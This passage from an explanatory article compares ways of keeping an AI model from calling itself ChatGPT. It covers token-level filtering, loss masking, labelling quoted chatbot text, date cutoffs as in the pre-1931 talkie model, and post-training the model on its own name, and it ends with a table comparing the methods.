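Rathi and Radford compared loss masking with replacing the unwanted tokens by a placeholder, which also hides them from the model as context. They wanted to remove medical knowledge while keeping related knowledge such as biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on the educational part of FineWeb. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens damaged biology knowledge less than dropping whole documents did.

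The advantage grew with model size. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Restoring the medical ability also took roughly four times as much further training on medical text after placeholders as after loss masking.

This is good evidence that token-level filtering can work in pretraining, but Rathi and Radford did not test it on AI-generated text. A classifier can recognise much medical text by its subject, from words such as "catheter", but subject doesn't distinguish ChatGPT's advice about tomatoes from a gardener's. Rathi and Radford also found that randomly changing some of the classifier's labels made the filter much less effective, even at low error rates. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but that makes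 the model worse at everything else.

False alarms would remove a lot of human text here too. In the earlier corpus of a million documents, one in a hundred contains a 60-token quotation. A detector that found every quotation but wrongly marked 1% of human tokens would remove about 10 million human tokens, slightly more than the 9.4 million lost to a perfect document filter with a threshold of 0.05. Checking only documents that name a chatbot would reduce the loss to about 0.3 million tokens if these documents were 3% of the corpus and included all the quotations. Loss masking would make each mistake less harmful, because the wrongly marked text would still be in the model's input.

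The developer could instead put special markers before and after the quotation to label its source. The model would learn to predict ChatGPT's wording after the opening marker, and the developer would leave the markers out of the new assistant's chat template. Rathi and Radford mention earlier work that used control tokens in a similar way for toxic text.

Labels preserve more information than the other methods but protect the model less, because it still learns the wording, and some of that could affect its own answers. If some quotations are missed, the model would also learn that ChatGPT's wording can appear without a label. The experiments with TechNews and BusinessNews don't show whether a model would take such labels into account when a user asks for its name.

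### Two blunter rules

A developer could drop all text about AI instead of searching for quoted passages. The blocklist that flagged 9.30% of documents did this crudely, though its test didn't cover misidentification. This approach would remove the review (C), the parody (D) and the short story (E), which a perfect filter for AI authorship would keep. It would also remove criticism, safety research and ordinary news.

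The other rule is to use only text from before a certain date. If documents were dated correctly, a cutoff at ChatGPT's release would exclude all of its quoted and pasted answers but keep older stories about AI. The makers of talkie used a much earlier cutoff, the end of 1930, because works from before then are out of copyright in the United States.

According to Levine and colleagues, talkie has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. That is less than 2% of the size of FineWeb. They also trained a model of the same design on FineWeb with the same amount of computing. The FineWeb model did better on standard tests, but removing the questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

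Some later text got past even this cutoff. The team's filter looked for short word sequences that were out of place before 1931, but besides Roosevelt and the United Nations, talkie's output includes some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Such leaks are easy to notice in a model whose training text was supposed to end in 1930, but a chatbot's polite advice about homework would be much harder to spot in a corpus that was supposed to end in November 2022.

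Old text also has to be transcribed from paper, and AI text can get in during transcription. A model trained on the output of conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI-based software makes fewer mistakes, but Levine and colleagues found that it tends to insert modern facts.

In post-training, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Levine and colleagues then trained talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. Willison uses the word "vegan" for models trained only on licensed or out-of-copyright data. He thinks talkie's base model qualifies but the chat model does not entirely. A strict rule for pretraining data is therefore not enough for a developer who wants no influence from other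 chatbots. The team hopes to use its own historical models as judges in future.

### Teaching the model its own name

A developer who mainly wants to prevent misidentification may find it easier to keep all this text and teach the assistant its name. The developer would add post-training conversations in which users ask who made the model, in many wordings and languages, and the assistant answers correctly. This takes much less work than searching trillions of tokens for quotations.

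The surveys suggest that it can work well. Models such as Claude Opus 5.5 made no errors in ZenMux's tests, although their training data presumably included a great deal of text about ChatGPT. But the surveys don't show what each developer did, and hidden system prompts may have helped.

A model that gives the correct name in one language can also get it wrong in another, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in Chinese, and a later version can get it wrong too, as with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Developers should therefore test every release in every language it supports.

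Training a model to give the right name also doesn't remove what it learned about other assistants. GLM 5.2 introduced itself correctly but exaggerated Claude's style when told that it was Claude. Rathi and Radford make a similar point about dangerous knowledge, which post-training can hide but further training can bring back. The consequences are milder for a name, although fine-tuning an open model could make it start calling itself ChatGPT.

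The table shows what each method does to the six example documents if it works as intended. It assumes that every document, except possibly the short story, dates from after ChatGPT's release.

| Method | A: column | B: forum post | C: review | D: parody | E: short story | F: pasted article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop documents that are at least half AI text | Keeps | Drops | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Drops |
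| Delete AI-written passages | Removes 60 tokens | Removes 100 tokens | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Removes everything |
| Mask the loss on AI-written passages | Keeps the quotation as context only | Keeps the quotation as context only | Trains as usual | Trains as usual | Trains as usual | Trains on none of it |
| Label AI-written passages | Labels the quotation | Labels the quotation | No label | No label | No label | Labels everything |
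| Find quotations by marks and attribution | Finds it | Finds it if the marks or layout survive | Nothing to find | Probably misses it | Misses invented chatbots' names | Misses it |
| Drop all text about AI | Drops | Depends on the wording | Drops | Drops | Drops | Keeps, unless it is about AI |
| Use only text from before ChatGPT | Drops | Drops | Drops | Drops | Keeps if old enough | Drops |
| Use only text from before 1931 | Drops | Drops | Drops | Drops | Drops | Drops |
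| Teach the model its name | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
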